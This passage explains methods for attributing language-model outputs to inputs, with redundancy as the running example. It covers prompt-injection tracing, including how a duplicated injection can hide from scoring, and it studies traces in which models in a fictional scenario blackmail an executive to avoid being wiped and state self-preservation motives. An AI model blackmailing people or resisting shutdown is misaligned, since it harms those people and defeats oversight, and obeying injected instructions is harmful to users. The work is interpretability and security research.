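Liu and colleagues built AttriBoT to approximate leave-one-out scores for large models. Its first shortcut is caching. A language model's computations for a token don't depend on later tokens, so an experimenter who deletes the tenth passage can reuse the computations for the first nine. This halves the work in theory, but made scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice. The scores changed only by rounding errors.

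The second shortcut is hierarchical, scoring paragraphs before sentences. AttriBoT scores each paragraph by deleting it and keeps the highest-scoring ones, perhaps two out of ten. It then removes the other paragraphs from the prompt and scores the sentences in those that remain.

The third is a proxy, a smaller model from the same family that scores the large model's response. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. The proxy can also do the screening. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of the sentences that the large model scored unusually high.

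At its full speed-up of more than 300 times, AttriBoT attributed a response in about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues tested accuracy on three question-answering datasets by checking whether the approximation ranked the passages with unusually high exact scores near the top. At any given amount of computation, some version of AttriBoT was more accurate than the alternatives they tried, including *ContextCite*. The main experiments do not vary the amount of repetition already in the datasets' documents. If a passage has a copy that can support the response in its place, its exact score is near zero, so the test never checks whether the approximation finds it.

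The hierarchy can treat copies differently from exact leave-one-out, because it removes low-scoring paragraphs before it computes the final scores. Suppose A, B and C are in separate paragraphs. A's and B's paragraphs both score near zero, so small differences decide which of them AttriBoT keeps. If 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the final scores are:

| Paragraphs kept | A | B | C |
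|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | not scored | 1 |
| C only | not scored | not scored | 0 |

In the second row, the screening has removed the backup, so A gets full credit. In the third row, it has removed both copies, and C also scores zero because the model can no longer answer the question even with C in place. A proxy that screens passages can have the same effect. An experimenter can detect the third case by checking that the saved response is still probable after screening.

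### Random deletions and learned attention

*ContextCite* fits a linear model to random deletions. The model predicts the log-odds of the response rather than its probability, because a linear prediction can fall below 0 or above 1. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and deleting both had about the same effect as adding up the effects of deleting each alone, so a linear model suited this case well.

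A small number of runs is enough only if most sentences have no effect, so the fit uses the LASSO to set small coefficients to zero. To support this assumption, *ContextCite* counts how many sources are relevant to a response, where a source is relevant if excluding it changes the response's probability by at least a factor of two. Because this is a leave-one-out test, it would count both copies of a duplicated fact as irrelevant, so contexts with many duplicates look sparser than they are.

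Suppose the log-odds of "Linz" are 4 whenever the bridge prompt contains enough information and −4 otherwise. The best linear fit gives A and B coefficients of 2 each and C a coefficient of 6. Because the deletions are independent, the LASSO moves every coefficient towards zero by about the same amount. A penalty strong enough to eliminate a coefficient of 2 therefore removes both A and B and leaves C as the only source.

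The evaluation used two models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two with questions and one with news articles to summarise. It deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in log-likelihood. By definition, leave-one-out finds the single sentence whose deletion causes the largest drop, but it may not find the best three or five to delete, because that depends on their combined effect. *ContextCite*, using 32 deletions to compute its scores, did as well as leave-one-out or better. Redundancy may be part of the reason, but the experiment did not vary it.

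Fitting a new model for every response is expensive. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaced this step with a method called AT2, which uses the attention weights that the model computes anyway. An attention weight measures how strongly one attention head draws on a token when the model writes another. AT2 scores source $i$ as

$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(i),$$

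where $a_h(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the response. The coefficient $\theta_h$ expresses how far to rely on that head. AT2 learns the coefficients once, from random deletions on training examples, and can then score new responses without deleting anything. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it is about as accurate as methods that run many deletions for every response, and several times more efficient.

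AT2 can give credit to a passage even when deleting it would change nothing, if the heads AT2 relies on attend to it. Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so copies of a passage split the attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between passage A and everything else in a ratio of 4 to 1, so that A gets 0.80. With a copy, B, that draws the same attention, the ratio becomes 4 to 4 to 1, and each copy gets 0.44. In practice, a head may also attend more to one position in the prompt, and one copy would then get most of the credit.

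AT2 predicts the effect of deleting several passages by adding their scores. When the prompt contains two copies of a passage the answer depends on, no division of credit between them can predict every deletion correctly. If both copies score 0, the scores correctly predict that deleting either one changes nothing, but wrongly predict the same for deleting both. If each copy scores one half, the prediction for deleting both is correct, but the scores wrongly predict that deleting just one has half that effect.

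### Dividing credit between retrieved documents

Randl and colleagues score retrieved documents with Shapley values. They first generate a response from all the documents. For each subset of documents, they then calculate the probability of every token in that response, so each document gets a separate score for each token. For larger document sets, they estimate the values from about ten prompts per document using KernelSHAP, a standard approximation. They leave out a step that assumes the inputs are independent, because overlapping documents violate that assumption.

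In experiments with three language models, relevant documents consistently scored high and irrelevant ones scored close to zero. The models often ignored the document that the search had ranked first, or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. In some settings, such mismatches affected over 70% of questions. Leave-one-out scores could produce such mismatches through redundancy alone, since a top-ranked document with a copy further down would score zero. With Shapley values, the top document would keep about half the credit.

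Their measure of agreement between search and model can still miss documents that repeat the same fact. It counts a document as used if its share of the positive credit exceeds 1.5 times an equal share, which is 30% when there are five documents. If four of the five contain the same decisive fact and split all the positive credit equally, each has 25%, so the measure counts none of them as used.

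*MaxShapley* avoids deletions altogether. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates, from 0 to 1, how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources $S$ is

$$U(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} v_{ij},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of key point $j$ and $v_{ij}$ is the support that source $i$ gives it. Only the best available source counts for each point, so a second copy adds nothing to the total. The Shapley values of this function are easy to calculate exactly. If A supports a point with a rating of 1 and B with a rating of 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and A keeps the rest, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3.

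The bridge answer has two key points, that Brandt designed the bridge and that she came from Linz. If each has a weight of 1/2 and all ratings are 0 or 1, A and B get 1/4 each and C gets 1/2. C's share stays at 1/2 however many copies of A there are, because each key point has a fixed amount of credit. Ordinary Shapley values would give C 2/3, and its share would grow with every further copy of A. Copying still helps a publisher within the key point where A and B are alternatives, since a second copy of A raises its publisher's share of that key point's credit from 1/2 to 2/3.

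The drawback of this stability is that the formula gives A a value of 1/2 even when C is missing and the model cannot answer. The formula also measures support without checking what the model used, so a passage that the model ignored gets the same credit as an equally good one that it relied on. *ContextCite* calls this corroborative attribution. It may be acceptable for deciding what to pay publishers, but it does not show why the model wrote what it did.

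The experiments used 295 questions from three datasets. Each question had six candidate sources, which two annotators had marked as relevant or irrelevant. The Jaccard index is the number of sources that are both marked relevant and among the method's top choices, divided by the number that are either. On the MuSiQue dataset, *MaxShapley* reached 0.88 with 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values. Leave-one-out reached 0.52 on HotpotQA, and a version that deleted single sentences reached 0.26.

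The paper warns that leave-one-out gives too little credit to redundant support, but the experiments do not show that this caused its low result. The sources overlapped, but the experiments did not vary how much. Unlike the fixed-response methods, this version of leave-one-out generated a new answer after every deletion and had a language model grade it. In one case, the grader gave 0.3 to one answer and 1.0 to another with the same meaning. A score based on the difference between two such grades will be unreliable even without any redundancy.

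Some users may want to reward a second source for confirming the first. In an appendix, *MaxShapley* proposes giving $t$ sources that support a point a combined value of $1 + \lambda(t-1)$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Each of two equal supporters then gets $(1+\lambda)/2$. This makes sense if the sources are independent, such as two historians who worked from different archives. If one source copied the other, it adds no confirmation, and *MaxShapley* recommends removing or grouping duplicates first.

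### Scoring only unique information

Sengupta and colleagues call their score for unique information RISE. For a passage $C_i$, the other passages $C_{-i}$ and the model's next-token distribution $\hat T$, the formula is

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; \hat T \mid C_{-i}), \qquad \text{RISE}_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j}.$$

If B is always identical to A, then A adds no information once B is known, so $\Delta_A = 0$, and $\Delta_B = 0$ for the same reason. In the bridge prompt, C would get all the credit.

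They give two reasons for wanting this, apart from the concern about pasted instructions. First, if three retrieved passages come from one press release, crediting all three suggests that independent sources agreed. Second, a score that divides credit among repeated passages may change when someone rewords or reorders them, even though the answer stays the same.

One objection is that the score then attributes the fact to no passage, so an auditor who asks how the model knew that Brandt designed the bridge would find no source. The security argument can also count against the score. An attacker who pastes a false instruction into the context twice may reduce each copy's score to zero, which hides the instruction from anyone who inspects the highest-scoring passages.

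Sengupta and colleagues also state that adding a redundant passage leaves the scores of the existing passages unchanged. This conflicts with their result about exact duplicates, the simplest kind of redundancy. If A is the only passage that identifies the engineer, its score is positive, and adding an exact copy of A reduces that score to zero.

Their extension to groups can address this by using the same formula to score A and B as a single unit, conditional on everything else. The unit has a positive score because no other passage identifies the engineer. The experimenter has to recognise which passages belong together, which is easy for exact copies and harder for paraphrases.

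To vary redundancy, Sengupta and colleagues duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of the prompt, using GPT-2 and questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They compared scores only when the model's output had not changed. One measure was how far a method splits credit between duplicates, with lower values better. RISE scored 0.50, deletion 0.73 and attention 0.29. Attention therefore did better than RISE on this measure, although the paper describes RISE as better at suppressing redundancy than the other methods.

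A second test with 30 examples used overlapping retrieved passages. On a measure of how credit was split between the passages, attention scored 0.84, while RISE and leave-one-out both scored 0.0139. RISE and leave-one-out also had identical scores, to every reported digit, on a measure of whether deleting the highest-scoring parts hurts the answer more than deleting the lowest-scoring ones. RISE therefore had no measurable advantage over leave-one-out in this test. This is unsurprising if the aim is to give copies no credit, because leave-one-out already does that.

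### When another method disagrees with leave-one-out

You et al. used leave-one-out scores as the reference for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and identified two places where LRP departs from them. One is LRP's rule for multiplying two quantities, which can give different scores when the same calculation is written in a different form. The other is the softmax, which converts attention scores into weights. A variant of LRP that sends no credit through the softmax agreed better with leave-one-out.

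The first finding shows a fault regardless of how good a reference leave-one-out is, because two networks that compute the same function should not need different explanations. Whether the second finding shows a fault depends on the reference. If two sentences of a film review express the same opinion, leave-one-out gives both almost no credit. A method that gives each sentence half the credit will disagree with leave-one-out, but this does not show that the method is wrong.

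For the bridge prompt, the last column adds the scores of A and B, but this sum differs from the effect of deleting both, which changes the output by 1.

| Method | A | B | C | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear fit to random deletions, without the LASSO | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| *MaxShapley* | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
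| RISE | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Agreement with leave-one-out scores is the right test for a method designed to reproduce them, such as AttriBoT. For a method with a different aim, deleting whole sets of passages is more informative. In You and colleagues' cumulative test on longer reviews, both LRP variants did better than the leave-one-out ranking. But disagreement with leave-one-out is not by itself evidence that a method is good. A method might credit a passage about the weather as much as it credits A and B, and deleting that passage together with any combination of the others would reveal the mistake.

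### Tracing an answer back to injected text

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that a model will later read, a technique called prompt injection. An investigator who has the context and the bad output then wants to find every passage that could have produced that output. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2025) addresses this problem for long contexts. The method scores groups of passages, keeps the highest-scoring groups and divides them further, to avoid testing every passage separately.

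*ContextCite* ranked the injected text as the most influential source in more than 95% of its tests, both for hand-written attacks and for attacks found by an optimisation algorithm. This is a good result for finding one injection, but it does not show what happens when several passages each contain an instruction that would be enough on its own to produce the answer.

If any one of five passages is enough to produce the injected output, every leave-one-out score is about zero. A search that deletes groups of passages fails in the same way when the five are spread over more than one group. Deleting a random half of the passages rarely removes all five. With 32 runs, there is a 36% chance that no run removes all five, in which case the injected output appears in every run. With 256 runs, that chance is below 0.1%.

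Adding passages works better here than removing them. The investigator starts from a prompt with the user's question and no retrieved text, adds each passage on its own, and checks whether the bad output becomes probable. This takes one run per passage and measures the full effect of each of the five sufficient passages. It misses instructions that work only in combination, such as when one document defines a code word and another uses it.

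After removing the suspect passages, the investigator should generate a new answer from the remaining context. If the bad output returns, the context still contains at least one more passage sufficient to cause it, and the search has to continue even if the investigator has already found an injected passage.

### Asking the model which passage it needed

A user might simply ask the model whether A or B alone would have been enough. Randl and colleagues caution that the attributions a language model writes are not necessarily faithful to how it produced the answer. For two passages, though, an experimenter can check the claim with four prompts, keeping everything else in the context fixed:

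| Passages in the prompt | Answer if either would suffice | Answer if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | right | right |
| A only | right | wrong |
| B only | right | wrong |
| neither | wrong | wrong |

If the model still answers correctly with both passages removed, it could also have answered from memory or from the rest of the context, so "A or B" is an incomplete attribution. A fair test would mix cases where either passage is enough with cases where both are needed, only one works, or neither matters. Otherwise, a model that always replied "either would have been enough" would score well.

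These prompts test claims about what the model would have answered with different passages, but not claims such as "I took the name from passage A". When both copies are present, that claim may be true or false without changing any of the four answers, so checking it requires evidence from inside the model.

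## Attributing behaviour to reasoning steps and agent actions

Reasoning models write a trace of intermediate steps before they answer, and an experimenter can treat each sentence in the trace as an input. But removing a sentence is harder to interpret than removing a passage from a prompt, because the model generated the rest of the trace with that sentence in its context.

A model working on the bridge question might write "Brandt designed the bridge, so I need her birthplace" and then "Passage C says that Brandt came from Linz". If the experimenter deletes the first sentence and keeps the second, the answer will hardly change, because the second sentence already includes her name. This deletion measures only the first sentence's direct effect on the answer and ignores its influence on what the model wrote next.

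The experimenter can include a sentence's influence on later steps by deleting it and having the model write the rest of the trace again. But the model still has the prompt and the earlier steps that led it to the deleted sentence, so it may write the same thing in other words, immediately or ten sentences later. Unlike in preemption, where the backup exists before the removal, the model creates this backup afterwards, so the experimenter cannot find it in the original trace. Deleting the sentence once may therefore show no effect even if the model needs its content.

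### Resampling from a sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measures the importance of sentences in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to mathematics problems. It uses one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time. The traces average 144 sentences.

To score a sentence $S_i$, they had the model continue the trace 100 times from just before $S_i$ and 100 times from just after it. Each continuation, or *rollout*, runs to a final answer. The rollouts from before $S_i$ begin with a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. The difference between the two sets of final answers shows the effect of writing $S_i$.

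Some of the new sentences mean the same as the old one, so those rollouts show nothing about its absence. To filter them out, Bogdan and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors so that similar meanings give similar directions. They kept only rollouts in which the cosine similarity between $T_i$ and $S_i$ was below 0.8. The importance of the sentence is then the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers:

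$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A'$ is the answer after a replacement, $A$ is the answer with $S_i$ in place, and $\not\approx$ means that two sentences differ in meaning. The threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity in their data, so about half of all replacements count as different by construction.

Plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, had higher importance than recalled facts and calculations. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranked calculations highest. A calculation changes what the model would answer if it had to stop there, but once the model has a plan, it would often do the same calculation anyway.

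One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, its chance of reaching the right answer falls. In sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal, and its chance rises sharply. Forcing an immediate answer misses this rise because the model has not yet done the conversion.

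Bogdan and colleagues also measured how each sentence changes the probability that a particular later sentence appears. In a problem about counting the digits in page numbers, writing down the total number of 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22. Removing the total therefore makes the recheck more likely, which could offset part of the loss. Sentences that check earlier work generally had low importance, although some attention heads attended strongly to them. Their importance may be low because a model prevented from writing one check writes another, but checks also tend to come late, when the answer may already be nearly settled.

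A separate experiment kept the trace fixed and blocked all later text from attending to one sentence. This measures the sentence's direct effects, while resampling measures its total effects. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Noise in resampling accounts for some of the disagreement, and blocking attention also puts the model in a state it never normally encounters.

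### When the removed content returns

The similarity filter checks only the first new sentence, so the removed content can return in the second. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally examine such error correction. A follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), introduces two measures that account for it.

*Resilience* is the number of interventions needed before a sentence's content stops reappearing in the trace. The experimenter resamples from the chosen sentence and searches the new text for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match is close enough, the experimenter cuts the trace there and resamples again. The count stops when the new text contains no close enough match.

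The second measure, *counterfactual++ importance*, requires the content to be absent from the whole continuation:

$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

Suppose the model answers the bridge question correctly in 90% of rollouts when its trace contains "Brandt designed the bridge, so I need her birthplace". An experimenter cuts the trace before that sentence and generates 1,000 rollouts.

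| What happens to the content | Rollouts | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| It returns in the first new sentence | 400 | 360 |
| It returns later | 580 | 522 |
| It never returns | 20 | 2 |

Of the 1,000 answers, 884 are right, so a single deletion lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.4%. Among the 600 rollouts that don't immediately restate the content, 524 answers are right, or 87.3%. Accuracy is 10% when the content stays absent. The KL divergences for these three cases are 0.001, 0.004 and 1.76. With only 100 rollouts, the experimenter could not distinguish the drop to 88.4% from noise and would expect only two rollouts in which the content stays absent.

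### The cost of keeping content out

The 20 rollouts in the last row are only 2% of the model's rollouts, and they may be unusual in other ways. Suppose the model confuses the bridge with another one in 2% of rollouts, whether or not the sentence is there. In those rollouts, it never mentions Brandt and usually answers wrongly. The confusion would then cause both the missing content and the wrong answers, so the experimenter could get nearly the same table even if the sentence had no effect.

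Filtering rollouts on the first new sentence does not create this problem. The model's continuation depends only on the text so far, so choosing rollouts that start with a certain sentence is equivalent to inserting it. Filtering on the whole continuation also selects on later events, some of which may share a cause with the answer.

Cutting the trace wherever the content returns reduces this bias. The experimenter takes a rollout that mentions Brandt, cuts it at that point and has the model continue differently, instead of waiting for a rollout that doesn't mention Brandt. Most of the resulting traces come from rollouts in which the model had understood the question. They are still unusual, because the experimenter has repeatedly kept the model from writing what it was likely to write next. If the experimenter discards traces in which the content still returns after a maximum number of cuts,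 some of the selection bias comes back.

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of compute it requires. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences takes 14,400 rollouts, and repeated cutting adds more.

Their experiments show that the effect of an inserted sentence can depend on whether the model would have written it itself. They added expressions of doubt or ethical concern to traces in which a model was planning blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or the same model's other traces had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with similar meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In the text immediately around the insertion, the model ignored 11% of its own sentences and 25% to 28% of the others. On mathematics problems, however, it ignored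 32% of its own sentences and only 9% of the handwritten ones, so outside sentences are not always less effective.

### Stated motives for blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. A language model classified the outcome of every rollout into one of six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

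The traces often contain statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like an explanation for the blackmail. The ordinary importance score gave all types of sentence about equal importance. When a sentence's content also had to stay absent from the rest of the trace, plans mattered most, while statements about self-preservation had an average KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. These statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four interventions.

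A KL divergence limits how much the probability of any outcome can change:

$$|\Delta P| \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}.$$

A divergence of 0.003 gives a limit of about 0.04, so removing a typical self-preservation statement changed the probability of blackmail by at most about 4 percentage points. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are more like rationalisations than causes. They do not claim to have settled whether self-preservation influences the models, because their method examines only the text, not the network's internal workings.

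The high score for plans is partly built into the measure. A trace that never mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, so requiring the plan to be absent excludes most blackmail.

Self-preservation may still have influenced the model despite its low score, because the method removes content only from the chosen sentence onwards. The prompt still describes the planned wipe, and earlier sentences may express the wish to prevent it. If the model has written "Must prevent wipe at all costs" near the start, removing a similar statement later may have no effect, just as removing passage B has no effect while A is present. To test the motive, an experimenter would have to remove all such statements together or take the threat out of the scenario.

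### Removing the threat or the goal conflict

The blackmail scenario comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of *agentic misalignment*, which varied the scenario. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models had harmless business goals and could send emails. The study's chart, which Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes, crosses two conditions: whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans, and whether the model faced a threat such as replacement.

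| | No threat to the model | Threat to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **No goal conflict** | no sign of misaligned behaviour | misaligned behaviour |
| **Goal conflict** | misaligned behaviour | misaligned behaviour |

*Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the agentic misalignment study, reports that either a goal conflict or a threat of replacement could trigger harmful behaviour on its own, and that the models acted ethically when neither was present.

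The chart has the form of an OR, but it shows only whether misaligned behaviour occurred in each condition. Whether the two triggers are redundant also depends on how often it occurred. Suppose each trigger alone leads to blackmail in 40% of runs. If both together lead to it in 80%, their effects add up, and removing either one halves the rate. If both together also lead to it in 40%, removing either one leaves the rate unchanged.

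The prompt that Macar and colleagues used contains versions of both triggers, a threat of replacement and an executive's statement that the assistant's approach conflicts with the company's new strategy. The conflict might therefore have led to blackmail even in traces without any self-preservation motive. Self-preservation statements could then score low even if a threat of replacement were enough by itself to cause blackmail.

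### Reasoning that preserves the effect of a deleted hint

An experimenter who removes part of a prompt must also decide whether to keep the reasoning the model wrote when that part was present. Macar and colleagues studied this using multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the model gave the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint than without it. For each question, they took a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

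They then copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times. The model tended to give the hinted answer more often when they copied more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence accounted for all of it. Across their traces, the word "Wait", which often signals that the model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

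The reasoning therefore preserves part of the hint's effect. If an experimenter deletes the hint but keeps the finished trace, the hint's leave-one-out effect will be smaller than its actual influence on the answer.

### Finding the cause of an agent's action

AI agents work on a task over many rounds, using tools and reading the results. The record of this work, called a *trajectory*, contains instructions, messages, tool calls with their results, and stored memories. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 1,351 trajectories, many of which include planted malicious instructions. Annotators labelled a single earlier component as the main cause of one action in each trajectory. A language model helped with the labelling, and people reviewed the results.

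Chen and colleagues tested two simple methods. Leave-one-out deletes a component and measures the drop in the average log-probability of the recorded action's tokens. The agent does not act again, just as the response stays fixed in context attribution with a fixed response. The incremental method adds the components in their original order and credits each one with the resulting increase in log-probability. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

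| Recorded action | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 37% | 62% |
| Unsafe action | 54% | 34% |
| Refusal | 70% | 15% |
| All | 54% | 37% |

Leave-one-out worked much better when the cause came immediately before the action. For unsafe actions, it succeeded in 85% of these cases but only 37% of cases where other components came in between. For actions that carried out the user's task, its success rate fell from 100% to 12%. The 100% is weak evidence because those trajectories had only two candidates. The trajectories with a more distant cause had roughly seven candidates on average, so 12% is no better than guessing. The incremental method found the cause in 47% of these trajectories.

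Redundancy could explain this difference. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a certain hotel. By the time the agent pays, its messages and tool calls already contain the hotel's name and the dates, so deleting the user's request barely changes the probability of the payment. The incremental method credits the request because the request supplied the information first, just as adding inputs in a fixed order gives the first of two copies all the credit. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Longer trajectories are also harder to attribute because they contain more candidates.

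For some unsafe actions, they also labelled the steps that spread the malicious influence and the steps that carried out the action. On average, the three components with the highest leave-one-out scores included 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the action, depending on the source of the trajectories, but only 21% to 29% of the steps that spread the influence. This gap is expected when a method keeps the later text fixed, because an early step often affects the action through later steps.

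The benchmark cannot test whether a method handles two sufficient causes correctly, because the annotators label exactly one main cause in every trajectory. If two documents contain the same malicious instruction and the annotators label the first, a method that ranks the second document highest gets no credit.

### Three agents with the same answer

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a case in which three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any one agent is enough to earn all 14 points, so each leave-one-out effect is $14 - 14 = 0$, while each Shapley value is $14/3$, about 4.7 points.

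That example is constructed, but another test duplicated every agent in a set of 50 medical questions. Leave-one-out's rank correlation with the exact Shapley values fell from 0.575 to 0, and its average error rose from 15.08 to 21.18 points. Both results follow largely from the definition of leave-one-out, which gives every duplicated agent a score of zero. The error is then the total credit that the method failed to assign.

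In one of the original questions, agents A, B and C have Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0 but leave-one-out effects of 0, 8 and 0. Jiang and colleagues present this as a case in which leave-one-out loses credit even without redundancy. However, redundancy would produce the same numbers if A alone scored 6 points, B alone scored 14, both together scored 14, and C added nothing. Removing A would then leave the score unchanged, and removing B would lower it by $14 - 6 = 8$. The Shapley values would be $(6 + 0)/2 = 3$ for A and $(14 + 8)/2 = 11$ for B.

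Their own method uses a language model to trace each scored point in the final answer back to the agents whose statements support it, without rerunning the system. The model writes the result as an expression using AND and OR, and the method calculates Shapley values from these expressions. On the 50 questions, these values had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the exact ones, and the method needed a seventh as many model calls as the exact calculation.

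This method can still miss redundancy if the language model doesn't recognise a second source. In one case, two agents each identified a likely skin infection, worth 7 points, but the language model counted only the first agent's statement because the second was worded as a definite diagnosis. So the first agent got all 7 points instead of 3.5.

Rerunning the system without one agent has a different problem when agents read each other's messages, because the remaining agents may supply what the removed agent would have said. Jiang and colleagues also tried inserting false statements into an agent's output. This measures how much damage a faulty agent can do, which may differ from how much it normally contributes. They found cases in which an agent supplied little of the content but had enough control over the workflow to ruin the result.

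## Correlated features and duplicate training examples

Refitting a model means training it again without an input, instead of ablating the input in the fixed model. The new model learns to use whatever substitutes the data contains, so the input's score falls even if the original model relied on it heavily. Similarly, when researchers rerun a group of agents without one member, the others may supply what that member would have said.

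Suppose a model predicts a building's heating bill from two outdoor thermometers whose readings nearly always agree, and training happened to put all the weight on the first. Ablating the first reading ruins the model's predictions, but a new model trained without that reading uses the second and does almost as well as the original. Ablation measures how much this particular model relies on the reading, while retraining measures how much accuracy any model trained without it would lose.

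### Dropping a feature and refitting

Statisticians call the refitted version LOCO, for *leave one covariate out*, where a covariate is a feature. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define the LOCO score of feature $j$ as

$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the best possible prediction of the outcome $Y$ from all features and $\mu_{-j}$ is the best possible prediction from all features except $j$.

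A linear model with two features shows how correlation affects this score. Let

$$Y = \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is $r$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to either. The best linear prediction of $X_1$ from $X_2$ is $rX_2$. The remainder, $U = X_1 - rX_2$, has variance $1 - r^2$ and is uncorrelated with $X_2$. Substituting $X_1 = rX_2 + U$ gives

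$$Y = (\beta_2 + r\beta_1)\,X_2 + \beta_1 U + \varepsilon.$$

A linear model refitted without $X_1$ learns the coefficient $\beta_2 + r\beta_1$ for $X_2$, so it recovers everything except $\beta_1 U$. Its squared error therefore rises by

$$\psi_1 = \beta_1^2\,(1 - r^2).$$

For $\beta_1 = 1$ and $r = 0.95$, this is 0.0975. With uncorrelated features it would be 1, so the correlation lowers the measured effect by about 90%.

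If $\beta_2$ is also 1, each feature scores 0.0975, but dropping both raises the error by $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.95 = 3.9$. The separate scores add up to only 5% of the joint effect. Correlated features are not always redundant, however. If $\beta_2 = -1$, the outcome depends on the difference between the two readings, and dropping both raises the error by only $1 + 1 - 1.9 = 0.1$. The scores now add up to nearly twice the joint effect, but each is still 0.0975, so a user who sees only the scores cannot distinguish the two cases.

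### Permuting a feature in the fixed model

A common alternative is to shuffle one feature's column, so that each case gets another case's value, and measure how much worse the fixed model predicts. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that for a linear model the expected increase in squared error is proportional to the squared coefficient and does not depend on the correlation. The table compares this with other removals for $\beta_1 = 1$ and $r = 0.95$.

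| What happens to feature 1 | Model | Increase in squared error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by its mean | fixed | $\beta_1^2$ | 1 |
| Shuffled between cases | fixed | $2\beta_1^2$ | 2 |
| Redrawn from values that fit feature 2 | fixed | $2\beta_1^2(1-r^2)$ | 0.195 |
| Dropped | refitted | $\beta_1^2(1-r^2)$ | 0.0975 |

Shuffling increases the error twice as much as using the mean because it also inserts false information. The third row shows that the score can fall without refitting the model. A replacement that has to be plausible given the other thermometer will be close to the true reading, so the prediction hardly changes.

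Shuffling a feature ignores its correlation with the others, so it tests the model on combinations that never occur. Hooker and Mentch point out that in a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men. A linear model extrapolates to such cases along a straight line, but a flexible model's predictions for them may be arbitrary.

Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 cases with ten features, two of which had a correlation setting of 0.9. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and small neural networks both ranked these two above three other features with the same true coefficient, and often above a feature with a larger one. Linear models trained on the same data ranked the features in the right order. When Hooker and Mentch refitted the forests and networks instead, the correlated pair ranked lower than their coefficients would suggest.

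In Hooker and Mentch's analysis of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when they shuffled it in a fixed random forest but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest on the shuffled column, presumably because other weather and season variables carry much of the same information. When features are suspected substitutes, they recommend removing them in pairs and refitting, because scores for single features do not capture the joint effect. The title of the paper's 2021 version, which added Zhou as a third author, includes the point that variable importance requires "at least one more model".

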